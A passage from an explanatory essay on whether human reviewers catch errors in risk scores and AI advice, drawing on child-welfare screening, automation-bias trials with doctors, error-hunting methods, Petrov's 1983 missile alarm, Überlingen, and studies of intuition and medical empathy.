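When a score matched the team's decision, the caseworkers said so and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question it. Caseworkers generally dismissed mid-range scores as uninformative, and when a score contradicted their judgement, they looked for reasons why it was wrong. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed that the score would be 8, heard that it was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to "stick with 8". Only two decisions in the transcripts changed because of a high score. In one, a score of 20 prompted a caseworker to contact the colleagues already dealing with the family about a new allegation of sexual abuse.

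Many of the caseworkers' reasons were sensible. The model used 460 facts from past records but nothing from the current report, so it couldn't account for a recent divorce or a fresh injury. A team that closed a case with a score of 19 noted that the worrying history was old and that the agency had already investigated it. But some caseworkers explained the model's scores by assuming that a parent's criminal record would raise them, when this model didn't use criminal records.

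Suppose a fault had added ten points to the scores of half the families in Douglas County. The teams would probably have made much the same decisions, and they could have attributed each surprising score to the model's reliance on old records. The fault would have done little harm, but the teams might never have found it. If a wrong score had matched a wrong decision, nobody would have had a reason to review the case.

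A randomised trial in another Colorado county had a more encouraging result. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children whose families had been reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams deciding whether to investigate could see a risk score for only some families, chosen at random. Children in those families had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also lower, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

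The teams achieved this without doing more investigations overall or simply choosing the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them effort piecing together a family's history, so they paid more attention to the present allegation and recent changes at home. The model had no access to the allegation, but the staff did. They also knew this omission was important because, before the trial, they had gone through examples such as a child with no history whose report contained a clear allegation of sexual abuse.

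Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. This estimate is less certain because the law did not allow a trial in which the algorithm decided by itself, so they simulated one. Their results also come from a single county, so they cannot show what such tools usually do. Eiermann (2024) examined more than a million investigations in 121 American counties and found that adopting risk models did not reduce the likelihood of later confirmed maltreatment. That study was not a randomised trial and did not measure hospital admissions, but it suggests that the benefits depend heavily on how an office uses its tool.

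### When doctors receive wrong advice

Researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice in laboratory experiments and measure the effect. Studies of pilots, doctors and military operators have found automation bias for decades. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who attributed the bias to how people divide their limited attention. People give less of it to checking a machine they expect to be right.

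Language models such as ChatGPT may make the problem worse, because they present wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a trial of this risk. As NEJM Clinician describes it, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI each diagnosed six fictitious patients, with the option of consulting advice from GPT-4o. The researchers offered one group error-free advice and the other group advice into which they had inserted medically serious mistakes. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the advice, and those who received the flawed version scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

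These doctors had learned about the technology's weaknesses and were free to ignore its advice, so the result is a reason not to rely on training alone. It does not show how often wrong advice would mislead doctors at work, because the errors were deliberate and the patients were invented, so the doctors could not examine them or order more tests.

Two studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, give a better idea of how often people accept a wrong answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 per cent. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert switched sides to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these corrected a mistake, but 38 replaced a correct judgement with a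 wrong one. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

In the 38 harmful switches, the experts had already written down a correct answer and then changed it to follow the AI's wrong advice. These switches make up about 7 per cent of all assessments. The AI's advice was right in many of the other assessments, so the experts must have followed more than 7 per cent of the wrong advice they received.

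The other study tested an AI model for diagnosing lung disease, and the model's developers reported the results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) covers 5,264 observations in which pathologists had the model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of them, or about one in 44, and in 12 of those a pathologist did worse by adopting its wrong answer. That is 0.2 per cent of all observations, but a tenth of those in which the model was wrong. The 0.2 per cent figure is a reasonable measure of the overall danger while the model works well. If a new type of microscope slide made the model wrong half the time, the one-in-ten figure would be more useful, though it might still be too low, because the pathologists would be used to a model that was nearly always right.

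Explanations from the AI do not reliably help. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Adding pictures to explain the recommendations did not remove the effect. A faulty model's explanation is not an independent check on the model, and it may give people another reason to believe a wrong answer.

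### Looking for confident mistakes on purpose

The screeners and doctors had to make decisions, and it was not their job to find faults in the model. Computer scientists have tried giving people that job. They use "unknown unknown" more narrowly, to mean a case where a model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. Analysts usually send people the cases with the least certain predictions, so these mistakes are unlikely to be reviewed.

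In *Beat the Machine*, Joshua Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost (2015) turned the search for a model's errors into a paid game. In one version, a model judged whether web pages contained material that advertisers wanted to avoid, such as hate speech. People recruited online looked for pages that the model would misjudge. They earned more when the model was more confident in its wrong answer, which gave them a reason to search for its blind spots. They found more errors than the usual methods of testing did, and many more confident ones. The errors tended to fall into groups, each corresponding to a kind of page that the model had failed to learn about.

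In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described applying the idea to misconduct in financial firms. The model had learned from past cases, so he asked financial analysts to think of kinds of misconduct that nobody had caught yet or that people might not expect. He explained that models assume a "closed world" of the data they have, and he concluded that people should always be part of a machine-learning system. His research supports the narrower claim that people can find blind spots under certain conditions. A loan officer with a queue of applicants doesn't have the time to look for them, isn't paid for finding them and doesn't learn whether each attempt succeeded, as the people in his research did.

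Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), including Rich Caruana, who had worked on the asthma rule, developed a method that relies less on human imagination. Their paper, *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs from pictures in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. The model can classify every training picture correctly by colour alone, but it then confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

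To find such mistakes, the method first sorts the model's confident answers into groups of similar cases, each with a simple description, such as "white animals". A person then checks a few answers from each group. The method selects more answers for checking from groups where the person found mistakes, while still sampling the others occasionally. Statisticians call this a bandit method, after the gambler who tries several slot machines and plays more on those that pay out.

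Suppose a model has confidently labelled 10,000 pictures as cats, but 200 of them are dogs. Someone who checks 100 pictures at random will find two mistakes on average. Suppose also that the pictures fall into ten groups of 1,000, and all 200 mistakes are in the white group. Checking five pictures from each group takes 50 checks and has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one mistake. If it does, the other 50 checks can go to the white group, where a fifth of the labels are wrong, and should find about ten more. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their method on pictures and written reviews, after deliberately leaving certain kinds of case out of the training data. It found more confident mistakes than the alternatives they tried with the same number of checks.

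Both approaches work best when a person can easily see the right answer, such as whether a picture shows a dog. Nobody can tell just by looking at a loan application that the borrower will default. The grouping also depends on recorded features. If colour had not been recorded in any form, the white dogs would have been scattered among the groups, and the method would have done little better than checking at random.

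### Why an independent source matters most

Unlike the doctors in the GPT-4o trial, the hotline screeners had access to accurate facts that had not passed through the faulty system. If the county had replaced its database with a one-page summary produced by the same faulty queries, a screener checking a low score would have seen no recorded history for the family and become more confident in a wrong answer. An organisation that wants people to catch a model's faults therefore has to keep a separate source of facts available, even if the model makes it seem redundant. It also has to give people enough time to use that source, and avoid making disagreement so troublesome that they stop trying.

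Someone must also compare results across cases. Each screener saw individual scores that looked wrong, but a score can look wrong for many innocent reasons, as the Douglas County caseworkers pointed out. A monthly count of how often staff disagreed with the score, and in which direction, might have shown that scores were too low for families with long histories. A computer could do the counting, but a person would probably have to find the cause of the pattern.

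Even in the hotline case, people did not detect an unidentified factor. The county already knew that earlier reports mattered, had recorded them and had built a model to use them. The right figure was in the database, and screeners knew where to look. If the danger had come from something nobody had thought to record, the database would not have helped them. Something in the caller's voice might still have worried a screener, but the researchers had no record of the callers' voices, so they could not test whether such worries were justified.

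## Can intuition detect a danger nobody has identified?

A hotline screener who worries about a caller's voice without knowing why is relying on intuition, a judgement that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. Psychologists explain skilled intuition as recognition. The expert has met many similar situations and notices when a new one matches them or doesn't. Intuition can sometimes reveal a danger that nobody has identified, provided the danger changes something the expert knows well. But most hunches about rare dangers are likely to be false alarms, so the case for acting on one depends heavily on how much harm a false alarm would do.

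### Intuition as recognition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions worked. The two psychologists expected to disagree when they began writing about the subject together, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed on most points. They both accepted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In Simon's account, a cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. A small child recognises a dog in the same way, without being able to list the features that make it one.

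Chess masters are thought to know between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces, which is why a good move often occurs to them at once. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco found something similar when they studied fire crew commanders in the 1980s, in research published for the US Army as *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988). Under time pressure, a commander usually thought of only one option, imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it if he foresaw a problem. The researchers had expected commanders to compare two options.

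Klein's best-known story, from his 1998 book *Sources of Power*, is about a lieutenant who led his crew into a single-storey house with a fire in the kitchen. They sprayed the fire with water, but it flared back up. After a second attempt failed, they retreated to the living room. The lieutenant began to feel that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, a decision he put down to extrasensory perception. Almost immediately, the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known was there.

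Klein's explanation is more ordinary. The living room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, the water had less effect than it should have, and the fire was too quiet for its heat because the floor was muffling the sound. Each of these facts conflicted with what the lieutenant had learned from earlier fires, and he felt the conflict before he could say what caused it. FireRescue1, a trade publication for firefighters, tells a very similar story and also attributes the officer's bad feeling to several signs that formed a pattern.

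The lieutenant knew that something was wrong, but not what. If asked, he might have guessed that the fire was in the walls or the roof. He didn't need a diagnosis, because leaving the house would protect the crew from nearly anything that might be wrong with it. A vague hunch is much less useful when different explanations call for opposite actions.

The story is weaker evidence than it seems, because Klein worked out the explanation with a man who already knew that the floor had collapsed. Kahneman and Klein warn that people cannot be expected to explain their own decisions accurately. Researchers can use careful interviews to infer what happened, but they can be wrong.

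Kahneman and Klein also describe a study of nurses that is better evidence. In 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses in an intensive care unit for newborn babies. The nurses could spot babies who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. The researchers questioned them closely about particular babies and found a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a training programme.

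A formula built from the medical literature of the time would have left those signs out. The nurses used factors that no modeller had identified and that they could not have named themselves. So intuition can go beyond the known factors. But the danger itself was familiar. The nurses had seen many infected babies, and they soon learned from a blood test whether they had been right.

### When is a hunch worth trusting?

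Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

1. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues to what is going on or what will happen next.
2. The expert must have had a good chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Burning buildings meet the first condition fairly well, because there are probably early signs that one is about to collapse. Share prices don't, because traders would already have acted on any public information that reliably predicted them. A regular environment can still involve luck. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but with practice they get better at judging which bets are favourable.

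Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who often felt that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by examining patients' tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Every new case must have strengthened his trust in his intuition.

The two conditions help explain the results for bail judges and loan officers, who never learn what the people they jailed or turned away would have done. In a 1992 review of research on many professions, James Shanteau listed court judges and college admissions officers among those whose experienced members performed poorly. Livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts were among those who performed well. Nurses and doctors appeared on both lists because they were expert at some tasks but not others. Kahneman and Klein favour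 replacing the officer's judgement with an algorithm for personal loans.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a correct one. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

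A rare, new danger fails the second condition almost by definition. Suppose an expert handles 500 cases a year for 20 years, or 10,000 in all. She will meet a danger that occurs in one case out of 1,000 about ten times, which may be enough to learn something about it. She has only about a 10 per cent chance of ever meeting one that occurs in one case out of 100,000. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Even a veteran of hundreds of fires has had no chance to learn how that building will behave.

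### A broken pattern as a warning

This makes intuition look rather like a statistical model. Both learn from past cases, so both should fail when the future stops resembling the past. If so, we would have little reason to expect a person to do better than a formula after a distribution shift.

The best reply is that an expert can notice that a situation is strange without having met it before. Klein's lieutenant had seen plenty of ordinary kitchen fires and knew how they behave, so he didn't need experience of hidden basement fires to notice that something was wrong. His knowledge of ordinary fires met both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, even though the danger was new to him. Klein regards the ability to recognise anomalies as a sign of real expertise. He and Kahneman cite accounts of doctors who realise that a patient's symptoms don't fit any familiar illness and start a deliberate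 search for the cause.

Software can also flag a case that differs from past ones, but only if the difference appears in its data. Nobody was recording the heat in that living room or how quiet the fire was. The lieutenant's advantage was partly that he had information the software would have lacked, and a sensor might have supplied some of it.

Human judgement can therefore help detect unidentified factors, but only if the danger leaves some sign that the expert can perceive. The CDC, the American public health agency, investigated a fire in which two members of an ambulance crew entered a smoke-filled house to search for people. They felt very little heat. They knelt, struck the tiled floor to test it, and crawled forward one step. Then they heard a loud crack, and the floor gave way and they fell into a burning basement. One of them died. The danger was much the same as in Klein's story,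 but without the heat that had puzzled the lieutenant.

A bank's loan officer may see no warning sign in an applicant who has borrowed from twenty lenders in an afternoon, because both the applicant and the credit file look normal. Nothing in the account of intuition as recognition suggests that hunches can allow for a danger that leaves no trace, although some people argue that hunches already allow for dangers nobody has thought of.

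Most strange things are harmless. A house may be unexpectedly hot because the owner had the heating on, and an applicant may seem nervous because she dislikes banks. Kahneman and Klein think experts can be good at noticing that a situation breaks a familiar pattern, but doubt that people are good at telling which of their intuitions to believe.

### The Soviet missile warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet computers reported an American missile launch, detected by a new network of satellites that watched American missile fields. Within minutes they had reported five missiles on their way to the Soviet Union, and they rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in command at the bunker south of Moscow where the warnings were checked, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

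Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that he expected the United States to begin any nuclear war with a massive attack, and thought nobody would start one with just five missiles. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said the strength of the alert made him suspicious. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that this one could have passed them all in those conditions. Radar operators had also told him they saw no missiles.

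Petrov knew the system unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time improving its programs, and the Soviet Union had put it into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He also told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post*, "I had a funny feeling in my gut," in an interview quoted with a reprint of IEEE Spectrum's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000).

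These reasons sound stronger in hindsight than they were. Soviet radars could detect a missile only after it had risen above the horizon. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave about 15 minutes' warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites, so for roughly the first 15 minutes radar operators would have seen nothing even if the attack was real. The argument about five missiles assumed that the Americans would fight as Soviet officers expected. Petrov himself was unsure, putting the odds at 50-50 in his BBC interview and again in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). He became sure only after 23 minutes had passed and nothing had exploded.

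The alarm was probably caused by an effect that the satellite's designers had apparently not foreseen. The satellite on duty viewed the missile fields from a very shallow angle, which its designers had chosen to reduce background light from the sun. Forden and colleagues calculate that on that night the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were in a straight line. High clouds over the base could then have reflected sunlight that looked like the glow of a rocket. The following year the Soviet Union seems to have assigned another satellite to watch the same fields from a different direction.

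Petrov didn't know about the clouds either, but he correctly inferred that something was wrong with the system. His decision is one of the best examples of a person catching an error whose cause nobody had identified. It fits the recognition account only in part, because he had never seen a real attack and could not have learned from practice what one looked like on his screen. Most of the reasons he gave were explicit arguments about American strategy and the software. In this he was like the medical researchers who read the asthma rule and saw that it made no sense.

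Accounts differ on how much Petrov's decision mattered. The BBC says he broke the rules by not reporting an attack, and suggests that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if he had. But the general staff had already received an automatic alert, so he could only advise them whether to believe it. According to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, said that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radars to confirm an attack before launching anything. Several levels of command above Petrov would also have examined the warning. Still, relations between the two countries were so bad that month that Soviet leaders seem to have feared a surprise attack, and nobody can know how they would have reacted to a report that one had begun. Petrov made the right call under great pressure, but the claim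 that he prevented a nuclear war is unproven.

If Dvorkin is right, the main protection was a rule requiring two independent kinds of evidence, not intuition. If Petrov did prevent a war, simply having a human on duty was not enough to do so. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, who had been trained to obey, would have reported an attack.

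Petrov also rejected a popular explanation, that he held back because he didn't want to be responsible for a nuclear war, which is his character's motive in a film about that night. He said he had no time to think about that and was only trying to decide how far to trust the computer. Empathy may still make other people hold back.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian flight crew had to choose whether to follow a person or a machine. Their passenger jet, carrying 69 people, most of them children, was flying towards a cargo plane at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. In Zurich, an air traffic controller was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested, and he noticed the danger late. He told the Russian crew to descend.

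Seconds later, the automatic collision warning system on the Russian jet told its crew to climb. The system on the cargo plane told its two pilots to descend, and they did. The two systems had exchanged signals to coordinate their instructions. The Russian crew noticed the contradiction, but the controller, who did not know what the systems had advised, repeated his instruction to descend, and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

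In 2004, German accident investigators listed the controller's late reaction and the crew's descent against the automatic warning as immediate causes. They also blamed the controller's employer, which had tolerated leaving one person on duty at night, and the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about what pilots should do when a controller's instruction conflicts with the automatic warning. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots must follow the warning in that case.

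The Russian pilots were following a human instruction over an automatic one, not a gut feeling. Many people recommend trusting the human when the stakes are high, but here the human had less information than the machine. The pilots' descent might have been safe if the cargo plane had stayed level, but its crew obeyed their device and descended too. When several people rely on one coordinated system, a person who overrides it can make someone else's correct decision disastrous.

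### Why people hear about the rescues

Petrov's story is famous, and Klein's lieutenant appears in many books and talks about intuition, but neither case shows how often hunches are right. Rescue stories reach the public through several filters, most of which favour intuition.

False alarms are probably the most common result of a hunch about a rare danger, and the least likely to be remembered. If the lieutenant had ordered his crew out and the floor had held, the house would have suffered more damage, but nobody would have written about the incident, and he might have forgotten it himself. The same is true of an officer who feels uneasy, stays inside and finds that nothing happens.

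People who missed the danger may not survive to describe what they felt. Official investigations record some of these cases, but few people read them. The CDC's *A Career Captain and a Part-time Fire Fighter Die* describes a house fire in Ohio that resembled the one in Klein's story. A captain outside saw the smoke turn black and heavy and push out of the front door, and he asked the incident commander to get the crew out. One firefighter escaped, but although the captain had recognised a real warning sign, the other two died when part of the floor collapsed.

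People tend to classify disasters caused by someone's judgement as human error rather than failed intuition. In 1988, for example, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the US Navy's most technologically advanced ships, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking warplane and shot it down. Like Petrov, they had to decide within minutes, in a tense period, whether an attack was real, but they decided wrongly. The incident led the Navy to fund research on decisions under stress, and Kahneman and Klein write that it helped bring Klein's field of research together.

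Some of the bias runs in the opposite direction, because good hunches can go unnoticed. A nurse who asks for antibiotics early may save a baby without anyone realising how close it came to dying. Settling the question requires a record of every hunch, made before anyone knows the outcome, rather than more stories.

### How often would a hunch be right?

Such a record might contain mostly false alarms, even if the expert is very good at sensing danger. Suppose she has a hunch in 90 per cent of dangerous cases and only 5 per cent of ordinary ones, and that one case in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and she has a hunch in 90 of them. The other 99,900 are ordinary, and she has a hunch in 4,995 of those. Of her 5,085 hunches, 90 are right, or about 1.8 per cent.

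She has a hunch in 90 per cent of the cases where there is danger, but there is danger in only 1.8 per cent of the cases where she has a hunch. Someone deciding whether to act on her hunch needs the second figure. People who hear only about the 90 dangers she caught and the ten she missed will think her hunches are right nine times out of ten.

A hunch that is nearly always wrong can still be worth acting on. For every danger she catches, she raises about 55 false alarms (4,995 ÷ 90). If acting on a hunch always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile whenever a missed danger does more than about 55 times as much harm as a false alarm. Suppose that leaving a burning house unnecessarily adds £30,000 to the damage. Evacuating on a hunch is then worthwhile if the lives of the crew are worth more than about £1.7 million, as nearly everyone would agree they are. A hunch this unreliable would not be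 worth following for a routine loan, where a default costs the bank perhaps twenty times as much as a wrong refusal.

In general, let *h* be the proportion of dangerous cases in which the expert has a hunch, *f* the proportion of ordinary cases in which she has one, and *d* the proportion of all cases that are dangerous. Acting on her hunches pays when the cost of a missed danger, divided by the cost of a false alarm, is greater than

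*f*(1 − *d*) / (*hd*)

The table shows how the result changes with each number.

| Hunches in dangerous cases | Hunches in ordinary cases | How common danger is | Hunches that are right | False alarms per danger caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 55.5 |
| 45% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 90% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 11.1 |
| 90% | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | about 5,560 |

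An expert improves her record more by raising fewer false alarms than by catching the last few dangers. The rarity of the danger matters even more. This counts against hunches about unidentified factors, because many of the disasters people worry about are far rarer than one case in 1,000.

Very high stakes don't always strengthen the case for listening to her. In the original example, she has no hunch in ten of the 100 dangerous cases and in 94,905 of the ordinary ones, so about one in 9,500 cases without a hunch is dangerous. If a missed danger is more than 9,500 times as bad as a false alarm, a fixed rule that always requires the precaution is better than her judgement. Her hunches affect the right decision only when a missed danger is between about 55 and 9,500 times as bad as a false alarm.

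The calculation also assumes that people keep responding after false alarms. A crew that has left 55 houses unnecessarily may hesitate at the fifty-sixth, where the floor really is about to give way. It also assumes that there is a safe option, as there was for the lieutenant. Petrov had none, because either error might have been catastrophic.

Base rates did support Petrov, however. Warning systems sometimes produce false alarms, and no country had ever launched a nuclear missile attack. An officer who knew only that the siren had sounded should have thought the alarm was probably false, unless he believed real attacks were at least as common as false alarms. By that reasoning, Petrov's 50-50 estimate was too pessimistic, even before he considered the number of missiles.

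A fire service could measure its officers' hunches by asking them to report each one at the time. For a danger that nobody has identified, no such record can exist in advance, and *h*, *f* and *d* are all guesses. But an organisation can control how much harm a false alarm does. A doctor who feels that a case doesn't fit can order another test, and a loan officer can make a phone call before refusing anyone. When a hunch leads only to a closer look, a false alarm does little harm, and even hunches that are right once in a thousand times may be worth following up.

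## Does empathy guard against what a model leaves out?

Many people defend human judgement because a human being can understand what a decision will mean to the person it affects. *Your pain is not mine*, a critique of empathy in medicine, distinguishes cognitive from affective empathy. Cognitive empathy is the capacity to understand someone's state of mind from their own point of view. Affective empathy is a range of emotional responses to what they feel or to their situation. A loan officer might understand why an applicant is frightened but feel nothing herself, or feel upset by his tears without knowing what caused them.

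The claim that empathy makes up for a model's omissions could mean three things. Empathy may bring in information, because people tell more to someone who seems to understand them. It may restrain harm, because decision-makers feel how their decisions affect people. Or people may be owed a judge who can understand their position, whether or not that makes the decision more accurate. The first two claims need evidence about what empathy does, but the third is a moral claim.

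### What people tell someone who listens

The psychiatrist Jodi Halpern argues that doctors need empathy to get their facts right. For much of the twentieth century, American doctors aimed for "detached concern", which meant suppressing their own feelings and acting out of duty. William Osler, one of the founders of modern medicine, wrote in 1906 that a doctor had to be emotionally imperturbable to see into a patient's inner life. Halpern thinks doctors should practise "engaged curiosity" instead. The doctor assumes that she doesn't fully understand the patient, tries to find out exactly what he fears or wants, and responds to him emotionally as he talks. It is usually easy to see that a patient is upset about a diagnosis, but it takes some effort to learn which part of it upsets him.

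Halpern draws on observations of consultations in the United States, Norway and elsewhere. Patients tend to hint at something emotional before they talk about it, often with a gesture. They say no more if the doctor asks a question but her manner doesn't change, whereas they give a fuller history if her manner shows that she has noticed. The fuller history makes a correct diagnosis more likely. Halpern adds that many people who book an appointment for an ordinary physical complaint also have another reason for coming, such as depression, drinking or violence at home.

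She teaches medical students to ask patients, "tell me what I'm missing", which is one of the few methods that could reveal an unidentified factor. A form can cover only what its designers thought of, but an open question lets the patient raise something nobody had considered. The bank's loan officer would never have thought to ask whether an applicant had borrowed from twenty lenders that afternoon. The officer might still have heard about it if she had asked him how he was managing and given him time to answer. But he would have needed a reason not to hide it, and she would have had to realise that it mattered.

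The observations don't prove that the doctors' manner caused the disclosures, since patients who are ready to talk may also bring out warmth in a doctor. Warmth also doesn't always help. Halpern notes that a reserved teenager may say more about sex or drugs to an emotionally neutral doctor, who seems less likely to judge him. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people who believed that a computer was running an on-screen interviewer were less afraid to disclose things than people who believed that a person was running it. Some people may therefore tell a machine things they wouldn't tell a doctor.

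### Do patients of empathic doctors do better?

Two of the best-known studies of empathy and health used medical records instead of patients' opinions. *The Jefferson Scale of Empathy*, a study of a questionnaire on which doctors rate their own empathy, describes both. The first, published in 2011, covered 891 American patients with diabetes and their 29 family doctors. Patients were more likely to have their blood sugar and cholesterol under control if their doctor had a high score. Blood sugar was well controlled in 56 per cent of the patients of high-scoring doctors and 40 per cent of the patients of low-scoring ones.

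The second study, by Stefano Del Canale and colleagues, covered about 21,000 diabetic patients of 242 doctors in Parma, Italy. The rate of acute complications was 4.0 per thousand patients for doctors with high empathy scores, 7.1 for doctors with middling scores and 6.5 for doctors with low scores. Even if empathy caused the whole difference between the high and low groups, 400 patients would have to move from a low-scoring doctor to a high-scoring one to prevent one complication. The middle group had the highest rate, so complications did not fall steadily as empathy rose.

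It isn't clear what the questionnaire measures. Hojat, Louis and colleagues (2010) surveyed 535 patients of 29 doctors for *Patient perceptions of physician empathy, satisfaction with physician, interpersonal trust, and compliance*. Patients' ratings of their doctor's empathy did not differ significantly with the doctors' ratings of themselves. If patients can't tell which doctors score highly, it is hard to see how whatever the score measures could improve their health by making them more trusting or talkative. Perhaps conscientious doctors rate their own empathy highly and also monitor blood sugar more closely.

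Other studies ask patients to rate their doctors' empathy. Licciardone, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes*, followed 1,470 adults with chronic low back pain for 12 months. Patients of "very empathic" doctors reported less pain and better functioning than patients of "slightly empathic" ones. Empathy was more strongly associated with good outcomes than opioids or back surgery were. But people in the worst pain are more likely to have surgery, which can make surgery look ineffective. The asthma rule was misleading for a similar reason. Patients whose backs are improving may also rate their doctors as more empathic.

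This problem is extreme in surveys taken after a single appointment. In *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, patients rated their family doctor's empathy and their satisfaction. For face-to-face appointments, the odds of being satisfied were 36 times as high among patients who rated empathy high as among those who rated it low, after adjustment for other differences. If half of the low raters were satisfied, about 97 per cent of comparable high raters would be. An association that strong suggests the two questions measured much the same thing.

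Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but reviewers disagree about what they show. *Genetics, Epigenetics, and the Environment* summarises Nembhard and colleagues' review of 470 studies, in which 17 of 18 randomised results favoured greater empathy. That count doesn't measure the size of the benefits, and researchers may be less likely to publish a trial that finds none. Licciardone and colleagues describe the benefits in trials as modest and the evidence as low in quality, with no follow-up longer than three weeks. *Feasibility trial of a new digital training package* (Bishop, Howick and colleagues, 2025) also describes the evidence on patient outcomes as limited.

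Even a large benefit would not show that empathic doctors discover what a model lacks, because the benefit could come from trust. In some of the studies Halpern cites, patients failed to take about half of treatments as prescribed, and patients trust a doctor more if they sense that she is worried about them. A man who takes his tablets because he trusts his doctor will be healthier, even if she has learned nothing that wasn't in his file. None of these outcome studies counted how often an empathic doctor learned a decisive fact that was missing from the records. The observations of patients dropping hints are weaker evidence that empathy improves health, but they are more relevant to whether it uncovers missing factors.

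### Does feeling for someone prevent harm?

Some experimental evidence suggests that people are more reluctant to hurt someone who is physically close to them. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. When the victim was in another room, 65 per cent of volunteers continued to the highest level. The share fell to 40 per cent when the victim was in the same room, and to 30 per cent when the volunteer had to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate. Empathy may explain the difference, but so may the volunteers' knowledge that a victim in the same room could see who was hurting him.

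These volunteers already knew that the shocks were painful, so being closer seems to have made them give that harm more weight rather than revealing one they had overlooked. The most famous case of restraint is not a clear example of empathy either, since Stanislav Petrov said that dread of causing a nuclear war was not why he doubted the Soviet missile alarm.

Caring more about a harm changes the point at which someone acts, just as a doctor's threshold for withholding a treatment depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a bank must decide whether to repossess the home of a family that has fallen behind on its mortgage. If it thinks waiting in vain is as bad as evicting a family that would have caught up, it will repossess when the chance that the family never catches up is above 50 per cent. An officer who has visited the family might think a needless eviction is four times as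 bad as waiting in vain, and hold off until that chance is above 80 per cent. She will spare more families who would have caught up and more who would not, but she is no better than the bank's model at telling them apart. If the bank agrees with her about how bad it is to lose a home, it can write 80 per cent into its rule, which would then also protect families no officer has visited.

The higher threshold gives some protection against a missing factor. If an omission raises a family's figure from 30 per cent to 70, a bank with a threshold of 50 per cent will take their home and a bank with a threshold of 80 will not. But if the omission raises the figure to 90, both banks will take it. The higher threshold also makes the opposite error worse, because the bank will wait longer for families whose chances the model overestimates.

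Sharing someone's feelings can also lead to a fatal mistake, as in a case Halpern was involved in. A woman in her fifties, whom she calls Ms G, had a second leg amputated because of diabetes. Just after the operation, her husband told her he was leaving. She refused the dialysis that was keeping her alive, and within a day her doctors accepted her decision and increased her morphine until she stopped breathing. Two of them said they would want to die in her position.

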